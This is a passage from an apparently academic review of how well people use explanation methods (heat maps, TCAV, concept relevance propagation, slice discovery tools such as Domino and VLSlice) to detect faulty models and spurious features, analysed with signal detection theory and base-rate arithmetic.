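A warning about artifacts might help people distinguish faulty models from clean ones, or it might make them less willing to recommend any model. Signal detection theory, a standard framework for studying yes-or-no judgments, separates these two effects. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends it for studying people who make decisions with AI support, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models that check recommendations.

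Let $H$ be the share of faulty models that a reviewer rejects (hits), and $F$ the share of clean models that she rejects (false alarms). If $z$ converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve, her sensitivity $d'$ and her criterion $c$ are:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Sensitivity measures how well a person tells faulty models from clean ones. The criterion measures how much evidence of a fault she requires before she rejects a model, so a lower criterion means she rejects more readily. Suppose she rejects 50% of faulty models and 16% of clean ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1 and a criterion of about 0.5. After a warning, she rejects 84% of faulty models and 50% of clean ones. She catches many more faulty models because her criterion has fallen to about −0.5, while her sensitivity is still about 1.

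The TCAV medians look like a shift of this kind. Blinded participants gave the clean model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one 3, while informed participants gave them 3 and 2. The gap is one point in both groups, so the warning seems to have lowered both ratings without widening the gap. This is an interpretation of coarse medians, and Adebayo and colleagues do not make it. The control condition gives it some support, because the clean model's median was also a point lower among informed participants who saw no explanation. But with SmoothGrad and the influence ranking, the blinded and informed groups had the same medians.

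The control ratings also give some reason to doubt this interpretation. Informed participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 and the clean one 3, the reverse of the correct order. Compared with the control ratings, TCAV improved the gap by one point among blinded participants and two among informed ones, so one could argue that the warning helped. But the extra point comes entirely from the ratings of people who saw no explanation. They may have preferred the faulty model by chance, or because a model that uses an artifact can be very accurate on pictures that contain it. Either way, if two medians can differ by a point in the wrong direction without any explanation, the one-point gap with TCAV is weak evidence too. The individual ratings would be more informative than the medians.

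The study compared ratings both between people and within the same person. When one person rates several models, the order of the models can affect the ratings. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (713 participants in total) varied the order in which people saw correct and wrong explanations and found a limited but significant effect on how often they agreed with the model.

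For clean models, the medians were 4, 4, 3 and 4 in the blinded group and 4, 3, 3 and 3 in the informed group. A median of 3 indicates doubt rather than rejection, so no group as a whole called a clean model defective, though some individuals may well have. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, a median of 3 or 4 could mean that anywhere from none to about half of the group rejected the model. As for how many people rejected a model, the table shows only that at least half of the informed TCAV users rejected the faulty one.

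### False alarms in the heat maps

A false alarm can start in the explanation, before anyone has judged it. Adebayo and colleagues measured this by adding an artifact to a picture and explaining a clean model's output for it. Let $\tilde x$ be the picture with the artifact and $M(\tilde x)$ its ideal map. With the same similarity $S$ as before, the false alarm measure (FAM) and its variant FAM-GT, where GT stands for "ground truth", are:

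$$\mathrm{FAM} = S\big(E_{\text{clean}}(\tilde x),\, E_{\text{faulty}}(\tilde x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{FAM\text{-}GT} = S\big(E_{\text{clean}}(\tilde x),\, M(\tilde x)\big)$$

FAM compares a clean model's map with a faulty model's map of the same picture. FAM-GT compares the clean model's map with the map that a faulty model ought to produce. In both cases, a high value suggests that the explanation could lead someone to blame a sound model. With the tag as the artifact, FAM ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 and FAM-GT from 0.41 to 0.81:

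| Task and measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand radiographs, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Hand radiographs, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee radiographs, FAM | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Knee radiographs, FAM-GT | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds, FAM | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Dog breeds, FAM-GT | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

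Adebayo and colleagues take these figures to mean that the maps seem to highlight the tag even when the model ignores it. Clean models' maps can match the ideal map about as well as faulty models' maps do. For SmoothGrad on knee radiographs, for example, the similarity was 0.48 for clean models (FAM-GT) and 0.49 for faulty ones (K-SSD).

Guided Backpropagation had the highest K-SSD on all three tasks, and also the highest FAM and FAM-GT, so it was the best of the four methods at showing a known tag and the most prone to false alarms. An experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) suggests why. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and found that the maps from Guided Backpropagation did not depend on the weights of the higher layers. If a method's maps don't depend on much of what a network has learned, they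 will probably show crisp letters in a corner for any model.

Guided Backpropagation's K-SSD still exceeded its FAM-GT by 0.20 on hands, 0.13 on knees and 0.07 on dogs, and on knees and dogs its gap was the widest of the four methods. These gaps suggest a low criterion more than unusually poor sensitivity. On Sun and colleagues' chest radiographs, however, the method scored about the same whether or not the classifier used the tag, which suggests poor sensitivity.

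FAM can also be high when nothing would cause a false alarm. When the artifact was a blur, FAM ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, but the faulty models' maps barely resembled the blurred area. A clean model's map that looked like one of them would therefore not lead anyone to suspect a blur. FAM-GT avoids this problem because it compares the map with the artifact itself.

FAM shares the weakness that Cardozo and colleagues found in K-SSD and the CCM. In their toy task, FAM was 0.990 for ideal maps, which cannot raise a false alarm, and 0.996 for pure noise. It was 0.837 for real heat maps of flat shapes with a square in the corner, yet their trained classifier could tell about nine times in ten which kind of model had produced such a map. Someone who knew exactly what difference to look for might avoid false alarms that a casual reader would make.

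Explanations other than heat maps can also point to the wrong thing. The rationale models for beer reviews sometimes selected articles that carried no information about the label. Adebayo and colleagues consider TCAV less susceptible because its scores indicated that clean models did not rely on the artifacts. This judgment seems to rest on the scores for the artifact concepts, not on FAM as the paper defines it. In their summary of the tests, they report that the clean and faulty models' concept rankings were indistinguishable on FAM, which would count against TCAV under that definition.

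Even if TCAV's scores for clean models are right, they apparently did little to reassure participants who had just heard that tags might be a problem. These informed participants gave the clean model a median rating of 3 when they saw TCAV's short bar next to "tag", the same as informed participants who saw only predictions.

### An earlier study with 54 people

The 2020 paper also reports a user study, in which participants distinguished clean models from faulty ones more clearly. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated on a five-point scale whether the model was ready for customers.

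The faulty model had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had these backgrounds too. The ratings were:

| Heat map | Clean model, median | Clean model, mean | Faulty model, median | Faulty model, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
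| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

With the input gradient and SmoothGrad, people rated the clean model about one and a half to two points higher than the faulty one. With Integrated Gradients, the median ratings were equal and the faulty model's mean was slightly higher. The same people judged the same two models, so their ability to tell the models apart depended on the heat map. Adebayo and colleagues describe the overall response to the faulty model as uncertain, since some participants still recommended it.

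For SmoothGrad, the difference in medians was two points in the 2020 study and one point among the blinded participants in the 2022 study. The 2022 study used smaller and subtler artifacts, and many of its participants knew less about machine learning. The 2020 study used backgrounds, which are large, and most people know that a background should not determine a dog's breed. The 2020 study also had no condition without heat maps. Participants could see the pasted backgrounds in the photographs themselves, and some may have rated the model lower for that reason alone.

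Participants' stated reasons suggest that the maps influenced their decisions. For the faulty model, a majority of participants with each method said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. For the clean model, 30% of participants with the input gradient and 40% with SmoothGrad said that the map highlighted the part they expected.

The researchers also tested models with cruder defects. Participants rejected a model trained on random labels much more firmly than the one that used backgrounds, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. They said they relied overwhelmingly on the model's predictions, which were visibly wrong. The model that used backgrounds presumably labelled most of its test photographs correctly, because they had the same backgrounds as the training data, so its predictions didn't reveal the defect.

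### How often people call a clean model faulty

Medians and means do not show how many people would reject a clean model. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) counted wrong verdicts. The researchers trained two networks on everyday photographs, and one network learned to use a thick black border around the image. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom had no background in AI, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Participants saw explanations only for pictures with the border and answered yes or no to whether the border affected the prediction.

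One of the methods was the paper's own, concept relevance propagation (CRP). An ordinary heat map combines everything that contributed to a prediction. CRP draws a separate map for each of the main patterns that the network has learned to detect, and shows example pictures in which that pattern mattered. For three of the methods, the results were as follows, with a last column that applies the sensitivity formula to the average rates:

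| Method | Said yes for the faulty model | Said yes for the clean model | Sensitivity $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 27.4% | 1.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% | 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% | 0.1 |

People with Grad-CAM maps called the clean model faulty almost half the time, and people with Integrated Gradients performed at about chance level. For all five methods, participants were better at detecting the border's influence than at ruling it out. Participants had almost the same criterion with CRP and Grad-CAM, about −0.3, so CRP's advantage came from helping them distinguish the models, not from changing how suspicious they were.

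Participants' confidence did not reflect the quality of their answers. It was highest with Integrated Gradients, at about 77%, and nearly as high with CRP, at about 76%. Participants found the Integrated Gradients maps among the clearest and the CRP explanations the least clear. An engineer who chose a method because it was easy to read could have picked the least useful one.

These participants knew about the border and only had to confirm or rule out its influence. Their false alarm rates could be quite different for an artifact nobody had mentioned. The experiment also had only one faulty and one clean network, so the percentages may not carry over to other networks.

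In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to compare heat maps from two face-recognition models at a time, in 32 trials each. The fair model was trained on a balanced set of synthetic faces. One biased model was trained on data that showed light-skinned faces only from the front, and the other on data that showed dark-skinned faces only from the front. When comparing the fair model with the one biased on dark-skinned faces, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. When comparing it with the one biased on light-skinned faces, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time.

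The criterion has little effect on this kind of comparison, because even someone who distrusts all models has to pick one of the two. The near-chance figure therefore reflects poor sensitivity, not excessive caution. The 58.1% is more worrying because it differed significantly from chance. The maps must have contained some visible difference, but people tended to misinterpret it. Confidence did not systematically track fairness here either. These figures are not strictly false alarm rates, because picking one model over another is a weaker judgment than calling a model defective.

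Several other recent studies examine the opposite mistake, accepting a model that should be rejected. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied the amount of extra detail in explanations of a biased model, such as statistics on its accuracy, to see whether it would persuade people the model was fair. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that stated explicitly how much each feature mattered and in which direction. Compared with less explicit charts, they improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, raised perceived bias by 0.22 and lowered trust by 0.26.

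Lower trust was the right response, because the models were biased. But explicit charts might lower trust in a fair model just as much, for instance by giving people more numbers to object to. Without ratings of a fair model, we can't tell whether the charts helped people distinguish biased models from fair ones or only made them less trusting of both.

### What a warning is worth when few models are faulty

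Like the trained classifier's alarms, a person's rejection of a model means less when faulty models are rare. If a share $q$ of all models is faulty, the share of rejected or "flagged" models that really are faulty is:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{qH}{qH + (1-q)F}$$

Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 models, of which 10% are faulty. They flag 80% of the faulty models and 40% of the clean ones, which is within the range of the border experiment. They would then flag 80 faulty models and 360 clean ones, so only about 18% of the flagged models would be faulty. If half of the models were faulty and the reviewers flagged them at the same rates, about 67% of the flagged models would be faulty.

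Acceptance is more useful to the engineer than a flag. Of the 560 models that the reviewers accept, 20 are faulty, so the risk of a fault falls from 10% to just under 4%. One in 28 accepted models is still faulty, which may be too many for a hospital.

Catching more faults would hardly make the flags more reliable. If the reviewers caught all 100 faulty models and still flagged 360 clean ones, about 22% of the flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct with 80% of faults caught, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 40% to about 9%. None of the methods in the border experiment came close to that. At the rates measured there, and with one model in ten faulty, about 27% of flags would be correct with CRP, 15% with Grad-CAM and 11% with Integrated Gradients, which is barely above the 10% the engineer would get by flagging models at random.

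She could add a second reviewer and act only when both flag a model. If their errors were independent, both would flag 64 faulty models and 144 clean ones, so 31% of the shared flags would be correct. But two people looking at the same misleading heat map are unlikely to err independently, so the gain would probably be smaller. The same arithmetic applies to an automated auditor that sometimes reports faults in clean models.

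*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also uses a measure that starts from the user's verdict, but it applies to single answers from a language model and captures the opposite mistake. It defines false trust as the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only the merits of an answer, and lowest when it gave both merits and demerits. This measure depends on the share of answers that are wrong, just as the value of a flag depends on the share of models that are faulty, so neither can be carried over from a balanced experiment to ordinary use.

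A high rate of false alarms would be tolerable if the engineer could check each flag quickly. If a reviewer has named the tag as the suspected cause, the engineer can compute a spurious score for each model and clear most of the 360 sound ones in an afternoon. But the engineer doesn't know what to test for if the reviewer has only given the model a low rating.

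## How well people form hypotheses about faults they were not told of

An engineer can test for a fault only after someone has stated it as a claim about the model that can be true or false. In confirmation, she starts with such a claim, for example "the model assigns grade 2 to knees with a hospital tag". In discovery, she has to form the claim herself from heat maps or example images.

*What Did My AI Learn?*, by Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, describes how data scientists work out what a model has learned. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) summarizes their framework as four steps: collect inputs and outputs, group them into schemas, form hypotheses and assess them. A user who already suspects the tag can go almost straight to assessing that hypothesis.

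The third step is easy to skip without noticing. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, give the example of a clinician whose heat maps highlight fat in the liver. She knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition and may assume that the model has learned this too, although the map is only a grid of numbers. To get a claim that can fail, Cinà and colleagues write it in the form "if $A$, then $B$". For a model that sorts road scenes into safe and dangerous, $A$ could be "the image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing", and $B$ could be "at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing". The validity of the claim $\theta$ is the share of cases meeting $A$ that also meet $B$:

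$$\mathrm{val}(\theta) = P(B \mid A)$$

This is the same kind of check that *EXSUM* applied to its rule about positive words. It measures whether the heat maps follow the pattern, so the engineer would still have to test the model itself. Someone also has to form the hypothesis about the zebra crossing before running the check.

### Choosing from a list of patterns

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) introduces a set of images for measuring whether people notice a model's biases. The images show two abstract animals, Peaky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of limbs points inwards or outwards. The researchers can correlate any other property, such as colour, with one of the animals. They chose invented animals because people bring their own ideas to real ones. In an earlier study with photographs, some participants started to reason about horse-riding equipment.

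Thirty people with academic degrees studied a grid of images arranged by the model's classification score, then rated six statements about the patterns the model might use. Most (83%) correctly confirmed that it used the limbs, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. They were better at rejecting two irrelevant patterns than at identifying these biases. Of the participants, 83% correctly rejected the background and 90% rejected a second pattern, which is the shape of the blocks in the paper's description of the study but the animal's posture in its results.

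Of these participants, 43% accepted the real colour bias and at most 17% accepted the background, so they were not just guessing. But they only had to recognise the biases, because the researchers had supplied the statements. More than half still missed each bias, and presumably even more would have failed to name it without a prompt.

The study tested no explanation method other than the grid. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared a similar grid with two more elaborate methods. In its images, colour helped to predict the animal when the limbs' position was ambiguous. The shape of the blocks correlated with the animal but gave no extra information, and the background and posture were unrelated to the animal.

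To learn which properties the network used, the researchers changed one at a time. Changing the limbs flipped 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. The last two figures are close, but changing the block shape moved the model's score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background moved it at random. The researchers therefore counted the limbs, colour and block shape as relevant.

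Each participant saw one of three displays. The first was a grid of 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. The second showed concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's activations, with the matching region highlighted in several example images. The third showed counterfactual interpolations, rows of images in which an animal changes gradually as the model's score for it rises or falls.

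The researchers could produce these rows because their network was invertible. It turns an image $x$ into features $\varphi(x)$, and a linear classifier with weights $w$ turns the features into the score $f(x)$. Moving the features along $w$ by a step $\alpha$ and running the network backwards gives a new image $\tilde x$ with a known change in score:

$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big), \qquad f(\tilde x) = f(x) + \alpha\, w^\top w$$

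Of the 240 people who completed the study, the researchers kept 192, mainly leaving out those whose written answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task. Participants had watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They marked five named properties as relevant or irrelevant to the model, so this too was recognition, and random answers would have been right half the time. These are the percentages of correct answers:

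| Display | Overall | Limbs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the grid overall. They helped people identify the limbs and the colour bias, but also led more people to blame the background. Applying the sensitivity formula to colour and the background alone gives about 2.0 for the grid and 1.7 for counterfactuals. For these two properties, counterfactuals seem to have made people more willing to call a property relevant, but no better at telling which one was.

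The false alarms occurred because the background did change a little along the rows, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant.

The result for concepts is worse than guessing. Taken at face value, it means that 81% of these participants called the background relevant, while only 46% said so of the limbs, which define the two animals. Participants' comments help explain the low figure for limbs. One expected the highlighting to single out the legs and spine if they mattered, but it always covered at least the whole animal. It is less clear why so many called the background relevant.

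With all three displays, participants tended to expect every image to support a hypothesis. One participant saw blue animals of both kinds and concluded that colour could not matter. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, while others realized that one animal was just more likely to be blue. An engineer could make the same mistake with the hospital tag. If she found a few tagged knees that the model did not place in grade 2, she might drop a correct suspicion.

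### How Domino and PlaneSpot group mistakes

In both Two4Two studies, the researchers had already put the possible faults into words. In slice discovery, an algorithm looks for slices, which are groups of similar inputs on which the model does worse than average, and the user, not the researchers, tries to describe what the inputs in each slice have in common.

A slice can point to a spurious feature. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) mentions networks that detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and that often fail on patients without drains. Someone who notices that the patients the model missed have no drains has good reason to suspect that it relies on drains, but she has to notice that something is missing.

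Their method, Domino, first runs every image through CLIP, a separate network that places images and matching captions close together in one space. It then assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group $j$ has a typical location in this space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. For images with locations $z_i$, labels $y_i$ and predictions $\hat y_i$, Domino chooses the groups that maximize:

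$$\ell = \sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i \mid j)\,P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions affect the grouping. With a small $\gamma$, the groups consist mainly of images that look alike, while with a large $\gamma$ the images in a group also tend to share the same kind of error.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the tested model's activations instead of CLIP. PlaneSpot compresses them to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third, and looks for clusters. It ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster with 30 errors in 60 images therefore scores 15 and ranks above one with 10 errors in 10 images, which scores 10.

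Plumb and colleagues tested PlaneSpot and Domino on models trained to fail on certain groups of images. With computer-drawn shapes, PlaneSpot found 88% of these groups and Domino found 64%. With real photographs, they found 48% and 38%, even under a more lenient standard for counting a group as found.

In a larger test by Eyuboglu and colleagues, with 1,235 combinations of data, model and slice, Domino identified 36% of the slices. Some of these slices came from a correlation between the label and something else, as with the chest drain. For such slices in photographs, sorting the images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's grouping. An engineer looking for a spurious feature might therefore do well to start with that much simpler method.

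### Fifteen people and an object detector

These tests measure whether an algorithm finds the right images, but not whether a person can say what is wrong with them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked people to do that and checked their answers. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and planted no faults, so the errors arose naturally. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the network's errors.

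Fifteen students with some background in machine learning each looked at 12 of these 60 slices, so three students saw each slice. They did not know which method had produced the slices. For each slice, they could see up to 20 photographs, with red borders around those in which the model had missed the object. They wrote down one group of photographs on which they thought the model did worse, marked the images that matched their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. This task tested discovery because the students had no list of groups to choose from.

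The researchers then tested the resulting 180 hypotheses on a fresh sample of photographs. For a described group $\Phi$ within all photographs $D$ of an object, the performance gap of a model $f$ is:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi) = \mathrm{accuracy}(D) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\Phi)$$

The researchers counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. To find photographs that fitted a description, they ranked the candidates with CLIP, checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40. They found fewer than 15 matches for 44 hypotheses, so the results cover the other 136.

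This search introduced a bias of its own, because CLIP seems to favour clear, typical views. The detector found broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. The main analysis therefore compared each group with other photographs that CLIP had chosen. The researchers also tried comparing the group with all photographs of the object, and a contrastive search that looked for photographs fitting the hypothesis better than the object's name alone. The percentages of correct hypotheses were:

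| Source of the slice | Main analysis | Compared with all photographs | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 20 | 48 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 41 | 67 |
| Domino | 73 | 53 | 89 |

The order is the same in every column, but the percentages vary so much that "73% correct" is hard to interpret without knowing how correctness was checked. In the main analysis, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than reported, because the hypotheses came from only 15 people, with three describing each slice, and so were not fully independent.

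People shown a random set of errors, which has no common theme by design, still formed correct hypotheses about a third of the time. A hypothesis counted as correct if it described a group that was hard for the model, so someone could guess that a detector misses objects half hidden behind others and be right without learning anything from the slice. Domino's benefit is therefore better measured by its lead over random errors, about 38 percentage points in the main analysis, than by its 73% rate of correct hypotheses.

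The students found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 images in the algorithms' slices, compared with about 9 for random errors. But for the two algorithms, the number of matching images did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% across all of the algorithms' slices.

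All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and for 30%, all three descriptions differed. The standard for equivalence was lenient, since only one of two annotators had to judge two descriptions equivalent. Differing descriptions can all be correct, because one slice can contain several groups that are hard for the model. But since people can draw different conclusions from the same slice, an engineer might learn more by asking several colleagues.

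Even a correct hypothesis of this kind does not yet identify a spurious feature. For one slice, all three students wrote that the detector underperformed on broccoli on pizza. If so, the detector might rely on the surroundings in which broccoli usually appears, or it might just have trouble with small pieces covered in cheese. The engineer would have to form and test a second hypothesis, this time about the cause.

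There is little newer evidence from people. In a study of four practitioners, all preferred *HiBug2* (2025), another slice discovery tool, to its predecessor on all four criteria. Putting a finding into words also seems to be difficult for AI. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested AI agents on finding relationships in simulated data. When the best agent missed a relationship, it had usually already come across the relevant variable, but it had trouble deciding where to search and describing precisely how the variable behaved.

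### How a slice of failures can mislead

A description can fit every image in a slice of failures and still be wrong about the model, since the algorithm chose those images partly because the model failed on them. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on zebras with people. If an algorithm returns only the 10% that the model got wrong, the user sees a coherent set of zebras with people on which the model's accuracy is zero.

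The same thing could happen with the knee model. Suppose its overall accuracy is 90%, and 300 of the test radiographs show a positioning cushion under the knee. The model classifies 270 of these correctly, so the cushion does no harm. There are also 60 knees with grade 2 arthritis but no hospital tag, and the model classifies only 15 of them correctly because it relies on the tag. An algorithm makes a slice of 20 images from each group:

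| | Knees on a cushion | Grade 2 knees without a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole group | 270 of 300 (90%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Accuracy in the slice | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Expected result on 40 new images | 36 correct | 10 correct |

The two slices look equally bad. The cushion might even seem the better explanation, since it is something the engineer can see, while the second slice has only a missing tag in common. If $a$ is the model's real accuracy on a group, and the algorithm selects a share $s_c$ of the correct images and $s_e$ of the errors, the accuracy in the slice is:

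$$a_{\text{slice}} = \frac{a\,s_c}{a\,s_c + (1-a)\,s_e}$$

For the cushion, the algorithm selected 2 of the 270 images the model got right and 18 of the 30 it got wrong, so the model's accuracy appears to be 10% when it is really 90%. The slice would reflect the real accuracy only if the algorithm selected both kinds of image at the same rate, but selecting errors at a higher rate helps an algorithm find failures.

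Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is why coherent slices did not lead to more correct hypotheses. Domino's exponent $\gamma$, which they set to 10, pushes it towards groups with one kind of error. Domino still had the best results in their study, so the distortion does not make slices useless. But the accuracy on the screen can't confirm a hypothesis formed from the same screen. To test it, the user needs new images from the group, chosen without regard to whether the model got them right.

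### Searching with and without a bias in mind

The students in Johnson and colleagues' study could not look beyond the 20 images. *VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) presents an interactive tool that lets people search for groups of images themselves. The tool is used to examine CLIP, which has no fixed task on which to make errors, so a slice here is a group of similar images on which CLIP shows a consistent bias.

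The user enters two captions, such as "A photo of a person" and "A photo of a CEO". The tool ranks the images by how well they fit each caption, and the difference between an image's two percentiles measures how strongly the model associates it with the added idea:

$$\Delta C(I) = P^{\text{CEO}}(I) - P^{\text{person}}(I)$$

An image at the 40th percentile for "person" and the 85th for "CEO" has a $\Delta C$ of 0.45. The tool clusters images that look alike and have similar $\Delta C$ values. Users can sort these clusters, search them by text and collect images into a named slice.

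Twenty-two people with experience in machine learning used either this tool or a plain list of images sorted by $\Delta C$. Each had 15 minutes to look for biases in what the model classifies as a CEO and another 15 for what it classifies as a nice house. For CEOs, one participant with the interactive tool had "a few biases in mind that I'm already aware of" and looked at gendered features and skin tone. For houses, the same participant was not sure what biases to expect and found that sorting and filtering the clusters suggested directions to explore.

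The first search is close to confirmation and the second is close to discovery. Both used the same tool, so the difference came from what the participant already knew. Several other participants also said that the initial clusters led them to ideas they would not otherwise have had.

The slices that people made support the same conclusion. In the house task, 34% of the concepts found with the interactive tool concerned housing density, cultural cues or signs of wealth, compared with 7.5% of those found with the list. People with the list more often recorded simple visual properties, such as black-and-white or blurry images. People with the tool also made larger and more coherent slices, though not significantly more of them. The study is good evidence that suggestions broaden a search. But we can't tell from it how many of the suggested biases were real, because nobody knew in advance which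 biases the model had, and the study did not test the participants' hypotheses on new images as Johnson and colleagues did.

### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

People tend to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis they have already formed, which is called confirmation bias. Cinà and colleagues trace the idea to a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason. Participants were told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and they tried to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried only sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both their guess and the real rule, any three numbers in increasing order.

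This bias can easily affect how people read explanations of models. In *HIVE* (2021), participants who saw explanations tended to believe that predictions were correct, even when they were wrong. An engineer who thinks the cushion is the problem can look through the failures and become more certain with each cushion they find.

One expert's use of *VISLIX* (2025), an interactive tool for checking vision models, shows how this might happen. While looking through a car detector's errors, the expert noticed snow in some images, searched for cars in snow, and moved a slider until the selection included five false detections and eight missed cars. The reported precision and recall imply that the detector had found only 3 of 11 cars. If the expert could see the errors while setting the slider, those figures have the same weakness as the accuracy in a slice, though snow may well be a real problem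 for this detector.

Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should retrieve counter-evidence, or examples that contradict the user's hypothesis. Existing tools mostly retrieve images similar to those that support it. For the cushion hypothesis, counter-evidence would be the 270 radiographs with a cushion that the model classified correctly, and seeing even a dozen of them should make the engineer doubt the hypothesis. Some students in their study asked for something like this. They wanted to see how the model did on more than 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check a description.

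In VLSlice, the user can take any slice and ask for clusters that look similar but have the opposite $\Delta C$. One participant had collected what seemed to be formal wear associated with CEOs. After using this and other features, he realized that the slice contained only men in suits, then looked for women's formal clothing separately. Several people with the plain list made the same kind of slice, labelled it "formal wear" and moved on. They were still quite confident in their slices, which annotators found less coherent.

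Successes within the described group can show that the hypothesis is false, as with the cushion, and similar images with the opposite result can show that it is too broad, as with formal wear. The study of VLSlice tested the whole tool at once, so its results don't show how much the counter-evidence contributed.

Other research on reducing confirmation bias has had mixed results. In an experiment described in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018), instructions to consider evidence on both sides reduced a closely related bias from 50% to 27.5%. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), however, people who evaluated claims remained substantially biased even under conditions designed to counteract the bias. Using a language model for the search may not avoid the problem either. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gave language models Wason's task and studied the same bias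 in how they choose which evidence to test.

Counter-evidence could also make people give up a correct hypothesis. The knee model classifies 15 of the 60 untagged grade 2 knees correctly. If a tool showed the engineer only those 15, she might decide that the missing tag made no difference, just as some Two4Two participants ruled out colour because they had seen exceptions. It would be safer to show her a random sample from the group she described, rather than only successes or only failures, and to give the model's accuracy on that sample next to its overall accuracy.

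## Methods that propose candidate features without being told what to seek

An engineer may never think of the hospital tag herself, but she would probably recognize it on a list. Several methods generate such a list automatically by enumerating features of the data or the model without suggestions from the user. They then rank the features by how strongly each is associated with the model's predictions or errors. A person or another model reads the top of the ranking and picks out the features that should not affect the answer. An intervention or a test on new data then shows whether each suspicion is correct.

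This partly replaces discovering a spurious feature with recognizing one among the candidates and then confirming it, but the procedure can miss the tag at any stage. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the candidates include the tag, then a 60% chance that it ranks high enough for her to read it, an 80% chance that she judges it spurious, and a 90% chance that the test confirms it. She would then find it about 30% of the time.

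Unlike the ranking by errors used in slice discovery, ranking by predictions does not require images on which the shortcut fails. If every grade 2 knee in the hospital's test set has a tag, a feature for the tag will match the prediction "grade 2" almost perfectly. A feature for the narrowed joint space may match it too, so someone still has to judge which of the two is a fault.

### Clustering heat maps and hiding objects

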